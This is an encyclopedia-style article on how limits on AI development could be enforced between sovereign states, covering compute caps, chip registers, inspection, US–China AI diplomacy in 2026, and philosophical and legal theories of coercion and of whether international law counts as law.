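# Enforcing limits on AI development between sovereign states

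## AI development limits and the lack of an authority above states

Enforcing limits on AI development between sovereign states is a problem in international law and political philosophy. An AI development limit is an agreed restriction on building more capable artificial intelligence. It might cap the computing used to train a single system, require a register of the chips used, or ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Several groups have proposed agreements of this kind, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has drafted one in full. A national government can impose such a limit on companies and punish those that ignore it, but no authority above states can do the same to them.

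Because there is no authority above states to enforce limits on AI development, people disagree about whether states may coerce another state that exceeds a limit. Coercion here roughly means using threats or force to make the state stop, or to leave it no acceptable alternative. People who expect superintelligence to endanger everyone tend to see such pressure as a form of self-defence. Others see it as a new pretext for strong states to police weak ones. Lawyers add that some kinds of pressure are lawful only against a state that has broken an obligation, so their legality depends largely on what the target had agreed to.

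### Compute and the kinds of limit

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI system, and by extension the chips that do it. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. To train a large language model, developers feed it text in small pieces called tokens and adjust its parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, a little after each batch. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six operations per parameter per token:

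training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One modern AI chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 475 years to do this, while ten thousand of them would need about seventeen days. For comparison, the European Union's AI Act requires extra testing and reporting from developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but leaves them free to exceed that threshold.

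Proposals to limit AI development focus on compute because more of it has, so far, fairly reliably produced more capable systems, and because the other inputs are hard to monitor. Anyone can copy research ideas and data onto a drive, but chips have to be manufactured, and few firms can make the most advanced ones. A large training run needs tens of thousands of these chips in one place or a few linked places, and a site of that size can draw as much electricity as a town, so a foreign government has some chance of noticing it.

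Training compute is an imperfect measure. If training methods double in efficiency every year, a system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take a quarter of that in two years, so a fixed cap will allow more capable systems over time. Developers can also split a training run across several sites, or use less compute in training and more afterward by letting the finished model reason at length. Whoever drafts a limit has to decide whether it covers split runs and compute used after training.

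To enforce a cap, a government must know about every large training run on its territory before the run starts. In practice, it needs a law requiring developers to declare their plans and data-centre operators to meter their customers' use, and an office with enough staff to check. The government must also obey the cap itself, which is probably harder because a military laboratory answers to the same ministers who would have to stop it.

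A chip register lists every advanced chip, with its owner, its location and each change of hands. The initial count comes from manufacturers' sales records, and owners then have to report transfers and allow spot counts. The register also needs to record who rents the chips, because a customer in one country can rent chips in another. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A register also has to cover chips from new factories. "China makes chips too," President Donald Trump told reporters that month, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks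 the Chinese industry is probably many years behind. If so, the register would be easier to keep now than after that industry catches up.

Inspection is the most demanding form of verification for states. Foreign officials enter data centres, compare the chips with the register, read operating logs, and perhaps re-run part of a training job to check the developer's claims about it. States are familiar with the idea because international nuclear inspectors do comparable work at reactors and enrichment plants. But a model's weights (its parameters after training) fit on a few drives, and anyone who steals them has the model. A state that admits a rival's nationals risks this theft, and risks more if the site also does military work.

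A ban on superintelligence needs some of this machinery. Nobody can inspect a superintelligence before it is built, so the parties would have to choose a proxy, such as a compute ceiling or a score on capability tests. They could then disagree about whether the proxy is appropriate.

### What it means to have no common authority

A common authority is a body above all the parties that can make rules for them, judge whether they have kept the rules, and enforce the judgment. If a French company broke a French cap on AI training runs, Parliament would not have needed the company's consent to pass the law, a court would hear the case even if the company didn't appear, and officers could seize its machines. A state that broke an international cap would not automatically face a legislature, court or police force with such powers.

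No legislature can bind every state. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United Nations General Assembly, where every member has a vote, can for most purposes only recommend. The International Court of Justice in The Hague can hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, either in advance or for that case. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a joint statement by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders covered, among other subjects, the jurisdiction of international courts. The UN has no army of its own, and although its Security Council can order states to act, any of the five permanent members can block the order.

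States keep most of their agreements most of the time, even without an authority above them, and a state with a grievance can retaliate. Whether rules without such an authority count as law is an old dispute, and the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes doubted that they do.

Arguments about enforcement often conflate three questions: whether an obligation binds the state at all, whether anyone else may compel the state to meet it, and whether compulsion would succeed. An ordinary debt shows why these need separate answers. Suppose Anna owes Ben a thousand pounds. She owes it even if Ben has no means of collecting it. But her debt does not entitle Carla, a third party, to break into Anna's house and take the money for Ben, even if Carla is strong enough to do so. Carla lacks standing to enforce, which is the right of a particular person, state or body to compel compliance and is separate from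 whether the target is in the wrong.

A state's obligations are easy to confuse with what other states can or may do to enforce them. A nuclear-armed state may have a duty to halt a training run even if no one could force it to. If a state breaks its word, that alone does not entitle any other state to bomb its data centres. A government that believes a training run threatens its people may claim a right to stop it whether or not the state responsible ever promised anything, but that claim needs a separate argument.

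### US–China diplomacy at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, no binding international agreement limited AI development. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but it sets no limits on AI development. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had only held talks.

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that more than two years had passed since the last official US-China AI dialogue, in May 2024. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new one. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the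 proposal. China's commerce ministry described an exchange at that month's trade consultations as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Days later Xi visited Washington. The White House then announced that the two countries had established a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents (Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's statement was similar, except that it said "AI" where the White House said "super intelligence", or SI. American officials use "super intelligence", Trump's term, to mean AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not a negotiation about banning superintelligence.

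Neither undertaking restricts what anyone may build, so a state could honour both while training its largest model yet. The channel's terms were also unsettled. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line. There is a need for such a line. The researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and could not see how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. But on 10 November Bessent was still describing the channel as something the two sides were establishing, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

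Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control" (also quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026), which is broader than Bessent's version and does not mention armed forces. Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, according to Volny's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat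 algoritmus*.

International law does not require agreements to be in writing. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held Norway to an oral assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish envoy. The judges knew what the minister had said because he had made a note of it. By contrast, the only detailed public account of the Shenzhen understanding comes from one side. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. Even by Bessent's account, the understanding limits how armed forces use AI but not its development.

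On the day he met Xi, Trump told the summit, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*). A day later he announced in Washington that he and Xi would do some "joint guardrails", but gave no details of their content, timing or application (KJZZ). The two remarks are hard to reconcile unless he objects to international bodies but not to a bargain with Beijing, and nothing public shows whether that is what he meant.

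It is also unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives 27 November as the date both sides had confirmed, but there seems to be no public report that they kept it. In December the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays the South China Morning Post. Bessent and his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject at APEC, but the exchange could still have taken place, since 27 November fell a week after the summit.

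China also seemed to have little interest in an actual limit. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, responded to calls for a slowdown from the heads of two American AI companies by saying, "Development is paramount". He would, however, accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times before the November summit that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

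### Three invented cases

No state has yet joined, broken or left a binding limit on AI development, so examples of enforcement have to be hypothetical. Suppose sixty states have an agreement that forbids any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, requires members to register their advanced chips and admit inspectors, and lets a member withdraw on six months' notice. In each case below, a state carries out a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the limit, which would occupy about 290,000 of the chips described earlier for a hundred days. Experts disagree about how dangerous the resulting system would be.

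In the breach case, a member state without nuclear weapons secretly exceeds the limit at an unregistered site. Satellite images show cooling equipment and power lines consistent with a data centre of the right size, and an engineer who has fled the country provides documents describing the training run. The government denies everything and refuses to let inspectors in. Foreign analysts think a breach is very likely, but their lowest estimate is just under the limit.

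In the exit case, a nuclear-armed member gives notice that it will withdraw, citing a rival's progress as a threat to its security. It complies during the six-month notice period, then openly exceeds the limit and publishes the size of its training run, so nobody disputes the facts. It bought most of its chips from other members before it left.

The state in the outsider case has no nuclear weapons, never joined the agreement, and took no part in the negotiations. Its government complains that the members set the ceiling only after training their own largest systems. It gets its chips from a domestic factory and from other non-members. The developer boasts publicly about the training run, and electricity and import records confirm its claims.

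The training run is the same size in each case, so the danger, however great it is, stays constant while the state's relation to the agreement varies. Giving nuclear weapons to the state in the breach case, or removing them from the state in the exit case, would change the consequences of compelling that state but not what either state promised.

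## What counts as coercing a state

States put pressure on each other constantly, and most of it is not coercion. In the exit case, a state bought most of its chips from other members before it withdrew. Suppose the remaining members form a coalition and want inspectors in that state's data centres. They could send scientists to argue that its training run is dangerous. This is persuasion, because it may change what the government believes, but the coalition will do nothing to the government if it disagrees. They could promise the state a share in their safety research if it lets the inspectors in. This is an offer, because refusing leaves the state where it was. In bargaining, both sides make offers and either can refuse. At the other extreme, the coalition could wreck the data centres, which is brute force because it works whatever the government decides.

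Now suppose the coalition stops selling advanced chips to the state and says sales will resume when the state accepts inspectors. The coalition uses no force, and the state is free to buy elsewhere if it can. But the government may feel it has no real choice. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether pressure like this is coercion.

Philosophers disagree about whether brute force counts as coercion. Kiener's *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes physical coercion, which acts directly on the body, from volitional coercion, which works through the victim's decision. The economist Friedrich Hayek, quoted in *Hayek's Conception of Freedom*, used the word only for cases in which the victim still chooses but "my mind is made someone else's tool". On his usage, a coalition would be coercing a state if it threatened to wreck a data centre but not if it wrecked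 the centre without warning, which is a strange result for anyone worried about how powerful states behave. Others count force as coercion because it usually accompanies threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that a prison holds its inmates with walls as well as with penalties for escaping. The wider usage suits relations between states better, since a government that wants a training run stopped may not care whether the other side gives up or can't go on.

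### Threats, offers and baselines

Most modern accounts of coercion start from a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. On his analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in simplified form, the coalition coerces the state only if all of the following are true:

- The coalition aims to keep the state from refusing inspectors.
- It tells the state that refusing will cost it its chips.
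- The loss of the chips would make refusing less attractive than accepting.
- The state believes the coalition.
- The state accepts the inspectors.
- It does so at least partly to avoid losing the chips.

If the state holds out and goes without chips, the coalition has only attempted coercion.

These conditions do not distinguish a threat from a sale, since a shopkeeper also tells customers that they will get nothing unless they pay. Nozick answered that a threat makes the target worse off than some baseline, which he described as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". His test compares that baseline with the outcome the target likes less, which in this case is having no chips.

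The coalition is making a threat if the baseline is normal trade. Its firms have sold chips to the state for years without asking for inspectors, so cutting off sales would leave the state worse off than it would normally be. But the baseline could instead be what the state is owed. Sellers can generally choose their customers, so if no contract or treaty promises future deliveries, the state has no right to new chips. The coalition is then making an offer, because it is proposing to give the state something extra in exchange for inspections.

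Nozick knew that "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. He imagined an owner who beats his slave every morning, and who one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does what he asks. This is an offer by the standard of what usually happens, but it is plainly a threat, because nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the target prefers, which for the slave is the one without beatings. But the chip buyer prefers normal trade, so Nozick's rule also makes the coalition's proposal a threat, and it favours anyone used to a good deal. According to the course handout *Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before but is merely making a poorer offer. The coalition could likewise say that it is merely making a poorer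 offer when it requires inspections in exchange for chips.

This comparison is less convincing if the coalition has cut off the state's other suppliers. The philosopher David Zimmerman argued that some offers are coercive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employer offers a destitute islander work for a pittance while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. On Zimmerman's view, the offer is coercive because the islander would do better without the employer's interference. A state can look elsewhere if the coalition merely declines to sell to it. But if the coalition also presses every other supplier to refuse, or stops the state from buying the machines to make its own chips, the coalition has partly caused the state's lack of alternatives.

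In a 1987 book, Alan Wertheimer made the moral baseline central. He thought a proposal coerces only if it threatens to leave the target worse off than it has a right to be and the target has no reasonable choice but to give in. On this account, the coalition does not coerce the state by refusing to sell it chips unless the state has a right to them. That right might come from a supply contract, a trade treaty or, more arguably, an assurance from the members that the state could rely on their chips and need not build a factory. Even then, a state with large stocks of chips could reasonably hold out, so the refusal would not coerce it. The state in the outsider case has its own factory and never bought from the members, so a proposal to supply it with chips in return for inspections would be an offer rather than a threat on either baseline.

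Philosophers call an account like Wertheimer's moralised because it requires judging whether the proposer would wrong the target before deciding whether the proposal is coercive. Its defenders think this matches ordinary speech. Kiener gives the example of an employer who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you", which few people would call coercive. Critics reply that a police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot is clearly coercing him, and is right to do so.

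A moralised definition of coercion is awkward in a debate about whether states may coerce one another. On its strictest version, a coalition with a good enough justification would not be coercing anyone, so the definition alone would settle the debate. Wertheimer avoided this by allowing that coercion, though normally wrong, can sometimes be justified. He also accepted that different disputes call for different baselines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. But it is clearer to describe the pressure neutrally first, and then ask whether the coalition is justified in applying it.

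The choice of baseline also affects whether the coalition or the state has to justify its position. If the baseline is normal trade, the coalition has made the state worse off and owes it a reason, such as the danger of the training run. If the baseline is what the state is owed, the state has to show that it had a right to the chips. The two sides could agree on every fact about the chips and still each insist that the other bears the burden of proof. Even a settled baseline would leave moral questions open, since threats can be justified and offers can exploit someone's desperation.

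### Coercion as an invasion of autonomy

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that coercion needs justifying because it invades autonomy, meaning a person's control over the course of their own life. His chapter *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986) connects this with the harm principle, under which the law may coerce people only to prevent harm. Raz was writing about governments and their citizens. If the principle also applies between states, a coalition could coerce a state into stopping a training run that endangers others, but not to protect the commercial lead of the coalition's own firms. Experts disagree about how dangerous the system would be, so whether coercion is justified would depend largely on how likely the harm has to be.

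Autonomy, in Raz's sense, requires both an adequate range of valuable options and independence from other people's wills. Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, used the example of a happy servant to show that these are different. Her enlightened master gives her plenty of good options and she doesn't want to leave him, but he would have her beaten if she tried. Abizadeh argued that the master still coerces her, because he threatens to use her body for purposes that are not her own. By the same reasoning, a threat to bomb a data centre would invade a state's independence even if the state had no plans to train anything there.

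Refusing to sell chips involves no physical force, so the objection to it has to be mainly about the options it leaves the other state. A state that can't buy the newest chips can still run its schools, trade in other goods and use the chips it has. It has a much stronger complaint if its hospitals and power grid depend on regular chip deliveries.

The political philosopher David Miller thought that a threat compromises autonomy if it compels a particular action, but usually not if it only rules one out. A demand to admit inspectors compels a particular action, while a demand to stay under a compute cap rules out one activity and leaves many others open. On Miller's view, the coalition would therefore have more to justify in demanding inspections than in demanding the cap, although many governments might find the cap harder to accept. In reply, Abizadeh rejected the distinction, pointing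 out that a law against murder is also a threat, even though people can easily avoid the punishment.

### Whether a state has a will

All these accounts are about people, but the idea of an autonomous state is old. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* reports that the ancient Greeks called self-governing cities autonomous and, with one exception, did not explicitly apply the word to individuals. A state has no mind of its own, however, so a coalition bends its will by giving a cabinet or a dictator reasons to change a policy.

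Whether this wrongs anyone depends partly on whom those officials act for. If citizens elected the government and support the training run, the coalition is overriding a decision the citizens made together. If a dictator ordered the run in secret, there is less self-government to override. But the coalition doesn't give citizens control of the decision just by taking it from the dictator.

Coercing a state often harms people who didn't make its decisions. Suppose the coalition's ban also covers chips for hospital scanners, and a minister turns the inspectors away. A patient then waits longer for a scan. The coalition may have a good answer to the minister's complaints, because he could end the ban by letting the inspectors in, but the patient can't let them in. The argument that citizens share responsibility for what their elected government does doesn't cover children or people living under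 a dictator, and in the breach case hardly anyone knew about the training run.

The coalition needs a separate justification for the harm to citizens, even if it is entitled to pressure their government. It could argue that the harm is small compared with the danger and that no gentler measure would work. It could also reduce the harm by exempting medical equipment or by refusing chips only to the company training the system. A narrower ban would be easier to justify but might put less pressure on the government.

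### Intervention and the Nicaragua judgment

International law regulates coercion between states mainly by prohibiting intervention. This prohibition is a rule of customary law, which rests on the general practice of states and their belief that the law requires that practice. The International Court of Justice gave the leading statement of the rule in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. In the early 1980s the United States had armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and had laid mines in Nicaraguan ports.

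In paragraph 205 the Court held that intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion to influence choices that a state may make freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The judges called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention. They did not define it, but said it is particularly obvious where a state uses force, either directly or by supporting armed groups. Decades later, *On Coercion in International Law* (2019) found that neither courts nor scholars had developed a definition.

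The Court dealt with economic pressure in paragraph 245. The United States had stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar import quota by 90 per cent and imposed a trade embargo. The judges said they could not regard these measures as a breach of the rule, and gave no reason. Disagreement among states may have influenced them, since developing countries had promoted UN resolutions against economic coercion and Western states had generally opposed them. The Court still found the embargo unlawful because it violated a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries.

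If a full embargo did not count as intervention, a halt to chip sales probably doesn't either, although it could break a trade treaty. Secretly disabling a training cluster is more likely to count. The Court held that paying the contras was intervention even though it was not a use of force, and did not look for a demand that Nicaragua could have met to stop the payments.

### Extortion and control

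In 2023 the international lawyer Marko Milanovic argued in the *American Journal of International Law* that lawyers had been using "coercion" to mean two different things. In coercion as extortion, a state demands something and threatens or inflicts harm to get it. In coercion as control, a state takes a choice away from its target, with or without making a demand.

The halt to chip sales is extortion, if it is coercion at all, because the government can still refuse the inspectors and go without the chips. Suppose instead that the coalition's hackers corrupt a training cluster's cooling software, so the chips overheat and the run ends. The government has not changed its mind, and may think it has an engineering problem. Nozick would not have called this coercion, since nobody communicated a threat. Milanovic would class it as coercion by control, and he compares such cases to hacking an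 election, which works best if the victim never finds out. The Lieber Institute's *Rethinking Coercion in Cyberspace* argues that the traditional test of coercion is increasingly outdated for cyber operations that disrupt elections or infrastructure. Milanovic's idea of control is one way to extend the test to them. If the coalition then threatened to make the state's next cluster fail too unless it admitted inspectors, that would be extortion as well.

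Milanovic leaves open whether control requires intent. Malware might spread from the cluster to a neighbouring country's power grid without the coalition meaning it to. If intent is not required, the coalition would still have intervened in the neighbour's affairs. A requirement of intent would let it argue that it had not intervened because the spread was accidental, although the neighbour might still have a claim under other rules.

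Another open question is how much harm extortion requires. On the narrowest view, only force, threats of force and support for rebels are enough, so the halt to chip sales does not qualify. On another view, the harm must violate the target's legal rights, so the coalition coerces the state only if it legally owed the state the chips. This test gives much the same answer as Wertheimer's moral baseline, with legal rights in place of moral ones. Milanovic would also include lawful acts that do severe harm. He compares them to blackmail, in which it may be legal to reveal a secret and legal to ask for money, but it is a crime to demand money by threatening to reveal the secret. By this standard, the coalition might be coercing the state in the exit case, because that state depends on the coalition's chips. Critics say that a test of severity is vague and could outlaw much ordinary diplomacy.

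Unlike Nozick, Milanovic thinks pressure can count as coercion even if the target does not give in. Cuba has held out against an American embargo for more than sixty years, and it would be odd if its resilience made the pressure lawful. It makes sense to ask whether the victim gave in when the question is about blame or consent, but a rule against intervention is supposed to restrain the state applying the pressure.

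Even severe coercion is not intervention if it concerns something the target has no right to decide freely. In the breach case, the state had promised to keep to the cap and admit inspectors. If the coalition withholds chips until the state lets the inspectors in, it is coercing the state but, on Milanovic's reading, not intervening in its affairs. The demand for inspectors is also easier to justify than a demand to shut the site would be, because the state undoubtedly turned the inspectors away, while analysts can't be certain that it exceeded the limit. Milanovic holds that a state enforcing the law acts at its own risk, so if the coalition disabled the cluster and the run turned out to be under the limit, the coalition would have intervened unlawfully.

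A state that exceeds the limit after leaving the agreement, or without ever joining it, is not bound by the agreement. A demand that it admit inspectors therefore concerns a matter it is free to decide, unless another rule, such as the duty not to cause serious harm across borders, already restricts that choice.

One objection to this reading is that it lets strong states appoint themselves as police. Milanovic accepts that it permits some unilateral enforcement, which he thinks is unavoidable without a common authority. He adds that an act may be unlawful even if it isn't intervention. Disabling the cluster could violate the state's sovereignty, and a ban on chips for hospitals could violate human rights. The coalition would then have to meet the conditions for countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that international law sometimes permits against a state that has broken the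 law.

### The European Union's definition

The European Union's 2023 Anti-Coercion Instrument, Regulation 2023/2675, defines economic coercion and allows the EU to retaliate with tariffs and other restrictions. Under Article 2, a non-EU country commits economic coercion when it applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act, and so interferes in their legitimate sovereign choices. EU institutions must consider how severe the measure is, whether it is part of a pattern, whether the country is acting on a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, and whether it first made a serious attempt to settle the matter.

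If the coalition's target were an EU member, the halt to chip sales would fit this definition closely, because it affects trade and is meant to make the state accept inspectors. The coalition's best defence would be that the danger of advanced AI is an internationally recognised concern, which would be easier to show with sixty states behind the agreement than with six. A target that had promised to admit inspectors would also struggle to present its refusal as a legitimate sovereign choice.

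The EU's definition does not fit the covert disabling of a cluster. Sabotage is not normally a trade or investment measure, and if nobody makes a demand, it is hard to say what the saboteur wants the government to do or stop doing. The definition covers the economic pressure that the judges in the Nicaragua case did not treat as intervention, but leaves out secret sabotage, which their reasoning would probably condemn.

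The regulation governs only the EU's response to pressure on itself and its members. But if the EU joined a coalition that withheld chips, the target could embarrass it by quoting its own definition of coercion. The EU would be an important member of any such coalition because a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

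## Whether rules without a central enforcer are law

A coalition that withholds chips from a state, or wrecks its data centre, will usually say that it is enforcing a rule. Sceptics doubt that there is any legal rule to enforce, because no common authority made it and none can uphold it. Their argument goes like this:

1. Law requires a sovereign, meaning someone who can compel everyone else to obey.
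2. States have no sovereign above them.
3. Agreements between states are therefore not law.
4. A state that coerces another in the name of such an agreement is therefore only using its power.

Even if agreements between states are not law, a coalition could justify putting pressure on a government to protect its own people from a dangerous training run, or to hold that government to its word. Whether the agreements are law still matters, though many international lawyers are tired of the question, and one called it a "1960's chestnut" at a 2009 conference. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) replied in *Outcasting* that most people think legal systems are valuable and deserve some respect, so whether anyone should respect or obey international law depends partly on whether it really is law.

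### Hobbes and the problem of performing first

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after nine years of civil war in England, Scotland and Ireland. In chapter 13 he wrote that "where there is no common power, there is no law." He imagined people living without a government. They are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with help. Nobody is safe, and even someone content with what he has may attack first because he can't tell what his neighbour is planning. Hobbes's real-life example was kings, who keep forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries.

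Chapter 14 explains why promises don't solve the problem. Suppose two rival states each have 100,000 advanced chips and agree to hand half of them to a neutral depot, one in January and the other in June. By June the state that went first has 50,000 chips and its rival still has 100,000. The rival already has what it wanted from the deal, so it has less reason to hand over its own chips than it had when it signed. The state due to go first can foresee this, so it keeps its chips.

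Hobbes concluded that such an agreement becomes void on any reasonable suspicion that the other side won't perform, unless a common power can compel both. The suspicion has to come from something new, since a fear that didn't stop someone from promising can't excuse him from keeping the promise. He thought agreements without enforcement were "but words", and his remedy, described in chapters 16 and 17, was for everyone to authorise one person or assembly to act for them all and to punish those who break their word.

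In the breach case, the satellite images and the engineer's documents give the other members the kind of new suspicion Hobbes had in mind. Oddly, on his account, this evidence releases them from the cap but doesn't give them a legal right to hold the suspected state to it.

Hobbes supports the sceptic less than he seems to. He never proposed a sovereign over kings, and thought their hostility did less harm than hostility between individuals, because kings at least protect their subjects' work. That reasoning may not hold for superintelligence, if it could destroy a state as easily as one man can kill another. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, he also answered a "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break promises whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replied that a known promise-breaker can't expect others to admit him to an alliance for their defence, except by mistake. He also thought that once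 one side has kept its part of an agreement, the other has good reason to do the same. So even in *Leviathan*, a party that breaks an agreement can be penalised by exclusion when there is no sovereign to enforce it.

### Austin and positive morality

The English legal philosopher John Austin turned the first premise into a definition. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), he described a command as a wish backed by a threat of harm from someone able and willing to inflict it. Law, in his account, consists of general commands from a sovereign, whom most of society habitually obeys and who habitually obeys nobody else. The rules between nations fail this test, so Austin classed them as positive morality, meaning moral rules that people actually hold, whether or not they are right to.

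Hathaway and Shapiro find two separate complaints here. The first is that general opinion among nations comes from no definite body, so it can't be a command. This complaint has little force against a written agreement between sixty named states. The second is that states have no superior, which applies to these sixty as much as to any others.

Under Austin's definition, only part of an AI development limit would be law. If France joined the agreement and passed a statute to implement it, the statute would be law for French companies, but France's promise to the other fifty-nine members would be positive morality. In the breach case, if the government is running the secret site, it has broken no law in Austin's sense, because he thought a sovereign could not have legal duties.

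Austin thought such rules influenced nations, which keep them for fear of provoking general hostility, so he could have described a halt to chip sales as a moral sanction. His followers were often more dismissive, and one Oxford professor, Thomas Holland, called international law "law only by courtesy". In 2000 John Bolton, later a US national security adviser, similarly argued that treaties are not legally binding internationally, because they have no equivalent of the set procedure in the United States for deciding a breach of contract claim and enforcing the result.

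### Kelsen: self-help as a sanction

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist, agreed with the sceptics that law needs coercion but denied that it needs a sovereign. In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945) he compared law with morality. Both forbid murder, but only law adds that if someone commits murder, another person designated by the legal order shall use coercion against the murderer. In a society without courts, the legal order might designate the victim's family rather than a police officer.

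In Kelsen's view, international law allows a state that suffers a wrong to retaliate, and when it does so within the rules it acts on behalf of the legal community. He called such an order primitive because it leaves enforcement to the injured party, but he still considered it law. On this view, an AI development limit can be law without a world police force, as long as there is a rule on who may do what to a violator. Its drafters could include such a rule, for example by allowing any member to suspend chip deliveries to the violator once inspectors report a breach.

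Self-help is weak because each state judges its own case. If the coalition in the breach case disabled the cluster and was wrong about the size of the run, the target could retaliate and call that a sanction too. A national court can also get the facts wrong, but its judgment still settles who may use force against whom. Self-help also depends on strength, since a small member may have the right to retaliate against a large one but no means of doing so.

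When Kelsen first developed this theory, he could count war among the sanctions. The UN Charter of 1945 has since forbidden states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. This leaves an injured state acting alone with milder measures, such as countermeasures, which on Kelsen's definition could make international law look less like law. By the legal scholar George Paton's test, however, the ban on force made international law more like law. He wrote in 1946 that law begins when a community regulates self-help, and that it was hard to speak of a legal system as long as every declaration of war was lawful.

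### Hart: obligation without organised sanctions

The British philosopher H.L.A. Hart rejected the premise that Austin and Kelsen shared. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he wrote that orders, obedience, habits and threats can't add up to "the idea of a rule". An obligation is more than the prospect of a penalty. A gunman's victim has little choice but to hand over his money, yet he has no obligation to. Someone who cheats on his taxes still owes them, even if he will never be caught.

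Austin's account also fits national law badly. Legislators pass laws that bind themselves, and such laws are hard to describe as commands to someone else. The US Constitution limits every branch of government, so nobody in the United States has the unlimited power of an Austinian sovereign, yet few people conclude that the country has no law.

Hart thought that a legal system for individuals must punish violence, for much the same reasons as Hobbes: people are roughly equal in strength and have many chances to hurt each other. In chapter X of *The Concept of Law*, he argued that states are different (Payandeh, 2010, *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*). An attack by one state on another is public, may draw in others, and can go badly wrong for the attacker, so states have strong reasons to avoid war even without organised punishment. States are also very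 unequal in strength. Sanctions might not control the most powerful ones, and would add little to the reasons the others already have to avoid war.

This argument works better for war than for AI training. A state can try to keep a training run secret, the run meets no armed resistance, and the result may be very valuable. The government has a built-in reason to stop only if it thinks the system would endanger its own country. In the exit case, the government instead believes that the danger lies in letting a rival get ahead. Hart shows that a limit could bind this state while it was a member, even if nobody could punish it, but his argument gives little reason to expect that the state would comply.

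Hart distinguished law from morality partly on the grounds that legal rules often draw arbitrary lines and people can change them on purpose, while nobody can amend morality by a vote. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on training runs fits this description of a legal rule. A slightly larger run would not be wicked, and the member states could halve the cap next year if training became more efficient.

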